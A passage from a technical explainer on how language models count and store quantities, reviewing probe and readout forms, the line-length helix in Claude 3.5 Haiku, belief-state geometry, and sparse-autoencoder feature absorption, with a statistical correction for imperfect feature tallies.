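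Dai and Fan also fitted linear readouts to six models with public weights. Past the capacity, the readout from an early layer kept rising with the true count, though in five of the six models it rose only 30–50% as fast as before. The readout from the last layer fell as the true count rose. No layer gave the exact number. The early layers still carry a rough indication of size, but the later layers make it worse.

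*Count Me If You Can*, a study of the geometry of counting in language models, reports that the internal states for neighbouring high counts lie three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts. A smaller disturbance is therefore enough to turn one high count into another. Suppressing certain components in the late layers improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20%, which suggests that part of the accuracy loss happens near the output.

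### Letters, reasoning and code

The best-known counting mistakes involve letters, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model usually receives a word as one or a few tokens rather than as letters, so it needs each token's spelling to count the letters. "Strawberry" has only three r's, so a limit of around 50 items can't explain a wrong answer.

The division into tokens may not fully explain the errors either. As Dai and Fan summarise it, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models encode the number of letters in early layers and that components in the final layers suppress it. If so, a model can give the wrong answer even after working out the number of letters.

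Counting items in a list tests a model's counting without requiring it to spell. Dai and Fan mixed a target item with other items and asked the six models how often it occurred. Answering immediately, the models were right only 10–48% of the time, even at counts well below their capacity for identical items. In three of the six, a readout from the internal state gave the exact count more often than the model's answer did. The readout also came within one of the true count more often than the models answered exactly, but that is an easier standard. So models can fail to add up or report a count even when no spelling is involved.

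Step-by-step reasoning should help a model count letters, because it can write out the word and number each letter. Dai and Fan's results suggest why reasoning helps much less with a row of identical items. If a model writes "that makes forty" partway through, nothing in the row shows which *a* was the fortieth. They compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The effect varied a lot between models. Among the six they examined internally, reasoning more than doubled one model's capacity and lowered another's by 40%. But when models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning improved 12 of the 13 models tested, by a median factor of 4.6. Each swap in the written history differs enough from the others for the model to refer back to it.

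The models could not run code in these tests, so the capacity of 627 applies only to counting without code. A one-line program can count a list of any length if it gets the right list, but a model that has to type the list into the program may miscopy it. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool, both made mistakes beyond a few hundred items. A program that reads the original file avoids this problem. Code is less useful if the diamonds exist only in a model's world model, because there is no file to read.

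### The kind of thing counted

A model's accuracy can also depend on what it is counting. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) gave four models lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The lists had no duplicates, and vertical bars separated the items. Each kind of item had twenty lists in each of four length ranges, from 7–17 items up to 550–650.

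The gap in accuracy between the best and worst kind of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, about 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. All four models were released before 2026. With 80 lists of each kind, chance could produce a gap of about ten points between the best and worst of six kinds, so the evidence is convincing only for o3 and Claude. Ríos-García and colleagues find it surprising that the models that count better have larger gaps. This may be partly arithmetic, since a model that gets few lists of any kind right cannot have a large gap.

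The researchers then looked for simpler explanations for the gap. Chemical names contain many more tokens than city names, but every model still had a gap of more than 25 points when the lists were matched by tokens instead of items. The three models other than o3 were better at putting a tag around each item than at counting the items, so they could often tell the items apart without getting the total right. Lists that already had tags hardly changed the gap for o3 and Claude, but reduced DeepSeek's to 2.5 points. More reasoning effort did not noticeably improve o3's accuracy and tended to widen its gap.

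Ríos-García and colleagues let the models run Python code before submitting each list together with its length. Accuracy improved, but the accuracy gap between kinds of item grew. The models had to reproduce the list as well as count it, and some kinds of item may be harder to copy than others.

A model's record of counting one kind of thing gives an overseer only weak evidence of how well it counts another. A model that counts cities accurately in lists of a hundred might still miscount diamonds in lists of the same length. Further training can also change how accuracy varies between kinds of things. Tulu 2 13B, an older model, had 20% accuracy on phone numbers. This rose to 30% after additional training on one dataset of human preferences, but was 21% after training on another. Neither dataset was about counting.

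### Comparing the answer with a probe

When a model's answer might be wrong, fitting a probe to the same state helps locate the problem. The table applies to patterns over many inputs, since the model's answer or the probe's estimate can be right by luck on a single input.

| Answer | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The state contains the count, and the answer may come from it. |
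| Wrong | Right | The state contains the count, or the instances for the probe to add up, but the answer doesn't reflect it. |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | The model may represent the wrong number, for example because it missed a stone. |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | The state has no exact count, or has one in a form that this probe can't read. |
| Right | Wrong | The count is in another layer or form, or the model works it out while writing its answer. |

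Even when the model's answer and the probe's reading are both right, the answer may not depend on the quantity that the probe reads. Dai and Fan changed that quantity at the final token of the question in their six models, and the answers stayed the same in almost every case. When they shifted the count at every item's position in the middle layers, the answers of three models changed.

The third row is the most useful for an overseer who wants to know what the model represents rather than what is really there. If one of the forty stones in the vault is hidden and both the answer and the probe give 39, the probe's count is wrong but may accurately reflect what the model represents. Agreement on a wrong number can also come from a shared tendency to give middling numbers, for example. Comparing inputs with the same true count can help distinguish these explanations. If, among clips with exactly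 twelve repetitions, the model's answer tends to be too high when the probe's is, both probably draw on the same information in the state.

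## Fitting a readout for an amount the model has stored

A probe can return the right number when the model's answer is wrong, but only if the probe's form suits how the model stores the number. A probe with the wrong form can make a precisely stored amount look vague or absent.

### The steps

Fitting a readout starts with collecting inputs whose amounts are already known. These should cover the whole range of amounts and every format that the readout will later be used on. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted readouts of the size of numerals in a text and measured their R², the share of the variation in the true values that a readout accounts for (1 is perfect). A readout fitted to ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10², and one fitted to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals.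 A readout fitted to both formats reached 0.998 on a mixture of the two.

The next step is to choose a layer and a position, since a language model computes a separate state at each layer for every token it reads. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave three models addition questions and could read the size of each number from the states at its last digit and the tokens after it. The readings were most precise in the middle layers of the Llama 2 models. Other quantities appear only in late layers, or only at certain tokens, so it's best to fit a readout at every plausible layer and position and compare the readouts on inputs not used for fitting.

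The next step is to choose the form of the readout, which the rest of this section is mostly about. The readout is then fitted, usually by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a readout with thousands of weights can match the examples by chance.

The last step is to report the error separately for small and large amounts, because a single overall score can mislead. Zhu and colleagues used numbers with two to ten digits, 1,000 of each length, and their readouts of the logarithm had a high R². But if the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a readout based only on the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99 while typically being off by a factor of 1.8. In the first layer, their readout responded mainly to length. Even in the best layers, fewer than half of the readings came within 1% of the true number.

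### Four forms of readout

The table gives the main forms. In it, *w*·*h* is short for the weighted sum of the activations.

| Form | Formula | What it assumes about storage | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *w*·*h* + *b* | Each extra instance moves the state the same distance in the same direction | Errors follow a pattern, such as readings that are too low for all large numbers |
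| Logarithmic | 2 to the power (*w*·*h* + *b*) | Each doubling moves the state the same distance | The percentage error changes steadily with the size of the number |
| Circular, with period *T* | (*T*/2π) × the angle of the point (*w*₁·*h*, *w*₂·*h*) | The remainder after dividing by *T* sets a position on a circle | Numbers with the same remainder land at different angles |
| One class per number | The *n* with the highest *w*ₙ·*h* + *b*ₙ | Flat boundaries separate each number's states from those of the others | It works on the numbers it was fitted to and never returns any other |

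A logarithmic readout with a typical error of 2% is off by less than one diamond for a hoard of 40, but by 200 for a hoard of 10,000. It is better for estimating the rough size of a hoard than for detecting that one diamond is missing. Choosing between the linear and logarithmic forms can be hard, because a logarithmic curve looks nearly straight over a short range. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that language models place numbers on a scale that is logarithmic overall but straight enough locally for linear probes to succeed, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed.

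The circular form is for quantities that repeat. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with days and months. They treat a circle as one two-dimensional feature because no choice of axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or that never occur together. The circle lies in a plane, so two linear readouts can locate a state on it, and only converting that location into an angle requires a nonlinear step.

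Digits can lie on a circle too, with 9 next to 0. Suppose the ten digits are equally spaced around a circle, with no noise. The angle then gives every digit exactly, but the best linear readout has an R² of 0.63 and misses every digit by at least 0.5. It returns 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 7.1 for both 6 and 8, because a linear readout has the same value everywhere along any line perpendicular to its direction, and such a line can cross the circle at two digits.

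Real models can behave much like this. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, additions such as 327 + 471 and tried to read the first digit of the sum at the equals sign. The linear readout did badly at every layer. The circular readout and a readout with one class per digit both rose to about 92% accuracy in the last few layers.

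These figures are for the digit that the model was about to write. Readouts of the *correct* digit also reached more than 90%, although the model got half of the examples wrong, so they must have been right in at least 80% of the examples it got wrong. The readouts probably hadn't just learned to add, because Sun and colleagues could read the digits of both original numbers by the fifth layer but could read the correct sum only much later. They think the model holds partial, noisy information about the right sum and fails to make full use of it.

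A circle gives only a remainder, so it can't give a total by itself, but it can make a rough reading more precise. For example, if a linear readout returns 144, give or take 4, and a circle with a period of 10 gives a remainder of 1, the number is 141.

### Counting the characters in a line

In the most detailed study of a stored count, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, predicts line breaks. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a text starts a new line, a language model needs the number of characters in the current line, the number that fit, and the length of the next word.

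In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more including the space, so it doesn't fit. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit. The model's tokens aren't marked with their length, so it has to compute the character count itself.

To get inputs with known counts, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

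The count starts from the length of each token, which is already present in the model's initial representation of the token. Attention heads then combine the lengths. At each token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones and adds the result to the state. Five heads in the first layer matter most. Each of them puts all its weight on the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads it over the most recent tokens.

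Take a head that stays on the line break for four tokens and can cover eight more. Tokens average about four characters. If all the weight is on the line break, the line has at most about four tokens, and the head contributes an estimate of 16 characters. If none of the weight is there, the line has at least twelve tokens, and the head contributes 48. It then adjusts this figure up or down if the tokens it covers are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at other points, and the sum of their contributions gives an estimate for the whole line. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. So the model estimates the count from overlapping pieces of evidence and doesn't add up the lengths exactly. (It also has ordinary, non-attention layers, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads affect the count about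 four times as much.)

### The shape of the stored count

To find out how the state stores the count, the researchers averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which the averages differ most. Six directions capture 95% of the variation. In those six dimensions, the 150 averages lie along a continuous curve that twists somewhat like a spring, and the position along the curve gives the count.

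A method related to the sparse autoencoder found the same curve, divided among ten of its features that each respond to their own range of counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ranges are wider at higher counts, so the features distinguish short lines more finely than long ones. A single feature is a poor readout because its strength rises and then falls as the count grows, so the same strength can mean two different counts.

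Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a readout with one class for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error was 5 characters. A linear readout had an R² of 0.985, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 characters if each width contributes about equally to the data. A single direction is therefore good enough for reading the rough length of a line.

It's much worse at separating neighbouring counts than the shape of the curve would allow. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, who found a similar curve in the open model Llama-3.1-8B, describe its ideal form as a helix. The count *n* sits at the point

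(cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*), *n*/*T*)

where *T* is the number of characters in one full turn. One more character moves this point by 1/*T* along the axis but by about 2π/*T* around the circle, which is more than six times as far. A straight readout along the axis uses only the smaller movement. If the noise is equal in all directions, it blurs neighbouring counts about six times as much as a reading of the angle would. A straight readout *across* the axis does worse still, since it goes up and down as the curve turns and returns the same value for counts far apart. The angle alone can't distinguish counts that are a full turn apart. A good readout of a helix therefore uses the axis to find the right turn and the angle to find the place within it.

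To keep 150 counts clearly apart along one direction, a transformer would need enormous activations for the largest counts. It also rescales its states to a standard size before most operations, which would remove many of the differences. Giving each count its own direction would keep the counts apart but use up 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between these two options, but it can confuse someone fitting a readout, because the class for a given count responds strongly at that count, weakly at somewhat different counts, and then slightly more again further away. This faint second response comes from fitting a long curve into few dimensions and doesn't mean that the state holds a second count.

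The researchers had begun with linear probes and made little progress. They had not yet distinguished the length of the current line from the permitted width, and they didn't expect the width to appear only at the line breaks. They used the features to work out which quantities to fit, and where.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the width on a separate curve, at the tokens for line breaks, and certain attention heads compare it with the count. The weight a head gives to an earlier token depends on how well a direction computed from the current state lines up with one computed from that token. In the ordinary state, the direction for a count lines up best with the direction for an equal width, but only weakly, with a cosine of about 0.25 (1 is perfect alignment). Inside what Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, the cosine rises to nearly 1, and a count lines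 up best with a slightly larger width. In effect, the head has rotated one curve against the other, so it puts most weight on the line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width is. With one-dimensional codes, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep growing without marking where the line fills up.

The model uses several boundary heads, because a single head can respond the same way with 5 characters left as with 17. The heads usually come in sets of about three, each tuned to a different distance from the edge. The sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that gives the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the network, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along roughly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the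 boundary calculated this way ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

### Interventions and illusions

If the curve holds the count, removing it should damage line breaking and little else. When the researchers deleted the curve's dimensions from an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.

They then changed the count in the aluminum example by replacing each relevant state *h* with

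*h*′ = *h* − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average state for 42 characters and μ_c is the average for some other count *c*. They did this in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, with the count at the second-to-last token always six lower to keep the two consistent. This changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. The characters remaining could be altered in the same way.

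The account also led to a way to disrupt the model's predictions. The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads also give weight to the symbols @@, which programmers' tools use to mark changes in a file. In that setting, it can make sense to start counting at the @@ instead of at the line break. When the researchers put @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads gave some of their weight to the @@, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. They tried 180 two-character sequences in the same place, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that did serious damage mostly came from code, and sequences that drew more of the heads' weight tended to do more damage. This is good evidence for the account, because little about the task itself suggests that @@ would be more disruptive than other pairs of characters.

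Todd and colleagues tested the curve in Llama-3.1-8B by training the model to follow an ideal helix more closely, without any feedback on its line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely fell, to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes elsewhere in the state. A readout of the helix would have given a much cleaner count both in the trained model and in the original model with the copied helix.

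Other stored counts may be harder to work out. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately chose a task that is common in training data and that the model does well, and they suspect this is why the mechanism was so clear.

### Numbers that the model has read

The model has counted the characters in a line, whereas most research on numbers inside language models is about the value of a numeral in the text. A model that reads "forty diamonds" can represent 40 without having counted anything. A readout fitted to such texts might return nothing sensible for forty diamonds described one by one, and it might return 40 for "forty miles". Research on numerals shows which forms of storage are likely, but a readout for a count still has to be fitted to counts.

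Zhu and colleagues' logarithmic readouts are part of this research, and the direction they found affects the model's calculations. When they pushed the state of Mistral-7B along it in six middle layers, the model gave a larger sum in 73% of cases. In a second experiment, they took the question 5678 + 1234 and replaced the state at the 6 with the state from a question where that digit was a 9. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, the correct sum for 5978 + 1234. A readout at that token returns 56, the value of the digits so far, but the model uses the digit's own contribution of 600.

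More recent logarithmic readouts are more accurate but still not exact. Yuchi and colleagues got a median error of 2.3% on simple synthetic questions and about 19% on scientific papers. Even on the synthetic questions, comparing two readings was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%, so the readings couldn't reliably distinguish 40 from 37. A separate linear readout, fitted to identify the larger of the two numbers, was right more than 90% of the time, while the same models were right only 50–70% of the time when asked directly. The comparison could therefore be read from the models' internal state, even though the separate readings were too noisy to provide it.

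Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that such errors come largely from the form of the readout. They examined embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents each token before its first layer. The models they chose have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. This leaves just one embedding per integer, so an ordinary readout with one class per number would have no second example to be tested on. They got around this by computing the weights of each class from a formula. The score for the integer *n* is

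score(*n*) = (*A s*ₙ)·(*B h*)

where *s*ₙ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of *n* at many frequencies, and *A* and *B* are tables of weights that the fitting adjusts. Because *s*ₙ exists for every integer, the readout can return numbers that it was never fitted to.

The readout identified unseen integers almost perfectly in nearly every model and did better than the linear, logarithmic and binary readouts. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave-like pattern although the model is good at arithmetic. In Llama 3 1B, the readout misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those four embeddings to fit the pattern reduced the model's error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. The test is small, but it suggests that the model uses the pattern.

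These results are largely compatible with the logarithmic ones, because a model can store the rough size on a smooth scale and the exact value in waves, as the helix does with its axis and circle. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* planned to check for waves only if its smooth curves fitted with an R² below 0.2. They all fitted with an R² above 0.68, so it never ran the check. But an R² of 0.68 still leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, which waves could account for.

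A periodic pattern alone does not justify a circular readout, however. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that number embeddings can have a strong periodic pattern even when a linear classifier cannot read the remainder from them. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the pattern was visible, but numbers with the same remainder were so scattered that they overlapped with numbers that had other remainders. The readout's accuracy on numbers held out from the fitting is a better guide than a plot.

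### Reading an expected amount

When the input leaves the number of diamonds uncertain, a model might store a probability for each possible situation instead of one number. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such probabilities in small transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols.

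One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three states correspond to which of these comes next. Suppose someone starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1. That 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, because the random bit is a 1 only half the time. So the probability is 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If they then see another 1, it must be the random bit, so the next symbol will be 0. In general, the best possible predictions require updating the probabilities of all the states after every symbol.

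Shai and colleagues trained the transformers only to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear readout for each hidden state's probability, which can be written together as

*p* ≈ *W h* + *c*

where *p* is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would have, *W* is a table with one row of weights per state, and *c* is a list of constants. For a process with three states, the ideal probabilities form an intricate fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the readings from the final layer's 64 activations reproduced it closely. This also worked when they fitted the readout to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest.

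In another process, each pair of random bits is followed by their XOR. Fitting the readout for this process required the activations of all the layers combined, because the final layer was not enough. Some situations in the process lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The final layer only has to predict the next symbol, so it can lose that difference. A readout fitted to the last layer alone can therefore miss probabilities that the model has stored.

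If the probabilities are linearly readable, so is the expected amount. Suppose that in hidden state *s* the vault contains *n*ₛ diamonds. The expected number is the sum over all the states,

*E* = *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + … + *n*ₘ*p*ₘ

Each probability is approximately *w*ₛ·*h* + *c*ₛ, where *w*ₛ is the row of *W* for that state. Substituting this gives

*E* ≈ (*n*₁*w*₁ + … + *n*ₘ*w*ₘ)·*h* + (*n*₁*c*₁ + … + *n*ₘ*c*ₘ)

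The first bracket is a fixed list of weights and the second is a constant, so this is an ordinary linear readout. If the vault is empty with probability 0.5, holds 10 diamonds with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.2, the readout should return 11.

The probability of at least one diamond is linear too. It comes from the same formula, with each *n*ₛ replaced by 1 if the state has any diamonds and 0 if it has none. The variance is not linear, but it equals the expected square of the number of diamonds minus the square of the expected number, so two linear readouts, one for each expectation, are enough to compute it.

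Fitting a readout for the expected number doesn't require knowing any of the probabilities. The average is the guess that minimises the squared error, so a linear readout fitted to the *true* numbers of diamonds will tend towards the expected number. But if the model's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, the fitting can correct for that, and the readout will then return a better estimate than the model's own probabilities imply. This is a drawback for an overseer who wants to know what the model represents. Even an error of 0.001 in the probability of a state with a million diamonds changes the expected number by 1,000.

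So far, the evidence comes from very simple processes. In a post that preceded the paper, Shai (2024) notes that all the tests had used similarly small examples and that it's unknown how the result carries over to realistic models. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that the same linear form occurs in recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. But a large model can't store a separate probability for every possible state of a complicated world in this form. The twenty yes/no facts about the vault alone allow more than a million combinations, and a few thousand activations don't provide enough dimensions to hold an arbitrary probability for each one linearly. The expected number of diamonds needs only one dimension, so a model could still store it without storing the probabilities behind it.

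## Adding up instances when no total is stored

When a model represents individual diamonds but not their total, getting the total requires finding the diamonds and adding them up. This is easy if the world model is already divided into objects. Modular induction, a December 2025 proposal for learning world models that people can read, describes such a format for unchanging patterns in the Game of Life. The format compresses a grid into prototypes and pointers. A prototype is a stored pattern, such as the beehive, a ring of six live cells. A pointer specifies a prototype and where to copy it. Prototypes can contain pointers to simpler prototypes, and the topmost prototype is the whole grid. An idealised algorithm searches all the files in this format that reproduce the grid and keeps the smallest.

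To count beehives, a program counts the pointers to the beehive prototype, including those inside other prototypes, which count once each time the containing prototype is used. Suppose the grid has five direct pointers to the beehive and three to a larger pattern, the beehive with tail. If the larger pattern's prototype points to the beehive once, there are 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 beehives, or five if a beehive with a tail doesn't count as one.

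Counting the beehives with tails is harder. There are four ways to construct one without rotating the beehive, and the algorithm only detects exact repeats. If the grid contains three of each version, the file may have four prototypes with three pointers each, with nothing connecting the prototypes. A version that occurs only once probably gets no prototype, because storing one would take more space than it saves. To get the right total, someone has to recognise the four prototypes as versions of one pattern and then search for any instances stored cell by cell.

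Most real objects, such as oak trees, never repeat exactly, so a possible extension of the proposal lets instances differ from their prototype, which makes the description longer. But then the shortest description of everything is one big program that generates the whole world, and there are no pointers left to count. The proposal doesn't solve this problem. Limiting the size of each program doesn't reliably help, because several small programs can together act as a general-purpose computer and run the big program as data.

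### Tallying active features

A neural network has no pointers. The nearest equivalent is a feature that is active wherever the network represents a diamond. Since the network computes a state for every position (each token of a text or each small patch of a picture), a program can measure the feature everywhere and count the positions where it exceeds a threshold:

tally = the number of positions *i* for which *a*ᵢ > *t*

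where *a*ᵢ is the strength of the feature at position *i* and *t* is the threshold. Pang and colleagues made a tally of this kind on the Go board, and it was accurate because every stone occupied exactly one position.

A large diamond in a photograph covers many patches, and the feature may be active in all of them. In a text, the phrase "the pear-shaped diamond" covers several tokens. Merging neighbouring detections prevents the program from counting one diamond several times, but it also makes the program count two touching diamonds as one.

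A text can also mention one diamond repeatedly. If a duchess wears a diamond on Monday, lends the stone to her sister on Tuesday and has it back by Friday, counting mentions gives three diamonds instead of one. Merging neighbours doesn't fix this, because the mentions may be pages apart. The program has to work out which of them refer to the same stone. Counting mentions can also give too low a total, as with "forty diamonds", which is a single mention of forty stones.

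Other errors come from the features themselves. A sparse autoencoder may have several narrow features where a person would expect one general one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One autoencoder had separate features for words starting with a lower-case *l* and a capital *L*. Either feature alone would undercount the words starting with that letter. To detect such splits, they fitted a probe to the best feature, then to the best two, and so on. They checked whether the F1 score, which combines the share of instances found with the share of detections that are correct, rose by more than 0.03.

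Splitting is easy to correct for once someone has found all the narrow features. The program should count a position once if *any* of them is active there, because adding up separate tallies for each would count some positions twice.

### When a specific feature takes over from a general one

Chanin and colleagues also found a less obvious problem, which they named feature absorption. In one autoencoder, a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short". A narrower feature for that word is active instead. The narrow feature's direction overlaps with the S direction only about a fifth as much as the general feature's does, but the narrow feature is about five times as active, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the state.

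Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model relies on this contribution. Deleting the "short" feature affected the model's choice of first letter far more than deleting any other feature. But when they first removed the feature's component along the S direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

Absorption follows from the penalty on active features. Call "starts with S" the parent and "short" the child. Whenever the child is present, so is the parent. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each has to activate both on "short". It can save one by building the S direction into the "short" feature and silencing the parent, and it still rebuilds the state perfectly. If δ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the average penalty from the two features is proportional to

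*p*(both) × (2 − δ) + *p*(parent alone)

In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues made the parent present 25% of the time and the child 5%, always together with the parent. The penalty term is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with complete absorption. The trained autoencoder learned the absorbed version. Counting how often its parent feature fires would miss a fifth of the parent's instances.

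When the strength of the parent varied slightly, absorption was only partial. The parent feature had a strength of 1.00 when the parent appeared alone, but 0.22 or less when the child was also present. Whether a count includes such cases depends on the threshold.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real autoencoders using words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. They calculated the share of these words for which all the main features for that letter were inactive and a single other feature represented the letter instead. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active features, and it showed no obvious pattern across layers. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure excludes cases where several features share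 the absorbed direction or the main feature is weakly active. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another position. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, detects absorption from how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes, without deleting any features.

The most successful remedy for absorption so far is to train nested autoencoders, called Matryoshka autoencoders after the Russian dolls. The first few features have to rebuild the state as well as possible on their own, then a larger set that includes them has to do the same, and so on. Specific features can't take over some of a general feature's cases in the smallest set, because that set doesn't contain them. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this prevented absorption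 in a toy model where an ordinary autoencoder's parent feature failed to activate. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it also substantially reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B, although it doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features. The method is now widely used. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that it is used in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models.

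Anyone counting diamonds would still want to know which specific features might have absorbed "diamond", so the program could check those too. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that Matryoshka autoencoders don't show this, because they learn general and specific features without recording which belong together. If labelled examples are available, a linear probe is simpler. The S direction is still in the state when the model reads "short", and a probe can find it there. None of the autoencoder features that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as a probe did.

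Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse case, in which one general feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose the state for each fruit in a list is a shared fruit direction *v* plus a part of its own, *r*ᵢ, scaled by α. The combined state for *k* fruits is

*x* = *k v* + α (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ)

If the penalty for each active feature is λ, using a separate feature for every fruit incurs a penalty of λ*k* and reconstructs the state exactly. Using a single fruit feature incurs a penalty of λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The single feature therefore gives a lower total of penalty and error when λ exceeds α²*k*/(*k* − 1). With α = 1, this threshold falls from 2 for two fruits to 1.33 for four.

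This matters for counting because the single feature's strength would equal *k*, the number of fruits. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, Zhang and colleagues combined the states for one to four members of a category and passed the result to a sparse autoencoder. Activity along the category's general direction rose with the number of members (rank correlation 0.96 in layer 6). Because the researchers combined the states themselves, the experiment shows that the autoencoder responds to a sum, but not that the model forms one when it processes a list.

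### Correcting the tally

A tally from an imperfect detector can still give a good estimate if its error rates are known. Let *N* be the number of positions, *n* the true number of instances, *h* the hit rate (the share of instances it detects) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of empty positions it wrongly marks). The expected tally is

*T* = *hn* + *f*(*N* − *n*)

With 1,000 positions, 20 diamonds, a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, the detector should find 18 of the diamonds and mark 19.6 of the 980 empty positions. The expected tally is 37.6, nearly twice the true number, although the detector is right at almost 98% of positions. Solving the equation for *n* gives the correction:

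*n* = (*T* − *fN*) / (*h* − *f*) = (37.6 − 20) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 20

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works poorly for rare things because the result then depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The table shows the corrected values for a tally of 37.6 when the hit rate is right but the false-alarm rate is wrong.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected count |
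|---|---|
| 0.010 | 31.0 |
| 0.019 | 21.1 |
| 0.020 (correct) | 20.0 |
| 0.021 | 18.9 |
| 0.030 | 8.7 |
| 0.040 | −2.8 |

An error of 0.001 in the false-alarm rate changes the result by about one diamond, while the same error in the hit rate changes it by about 0.02 diamonds. Estimating the false-alarm rate from 1,000 positions known to be empty would leave a standard error of 0.0044, or about five diamonds in the result. Reducing that to half a diamond would take around 100,000 such positions.

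Even with the exact rates, the corrected count varies by chance. Its standard deviation is about 5.2 if errors at different positions are independent. A stricter threshold can reduce this variation, even though the detector then misses more diamonds. For example, with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the standard deviation falls to about 3.3. A small false-alarm rate is also easier to estimate precisely.

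The correction assumes that the rates measured on the labelled examples also apply to the new input. Absorption can break this assumption. Suppose a "diamond" feature detects every loose diamond but none set in rings, and a tenth of the diamonds in the labelled examples were in rings. Its hit rate on those examples is 0.9. In a vault with 20 diamond rings and no loose diamonds, the expected tally is 19.6, all of it false alarms, and the corrected count is about zero. Whoever measures the hit rate should therefore measure it separately for each kind of diamond that might appear.

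### How a transformer can add up

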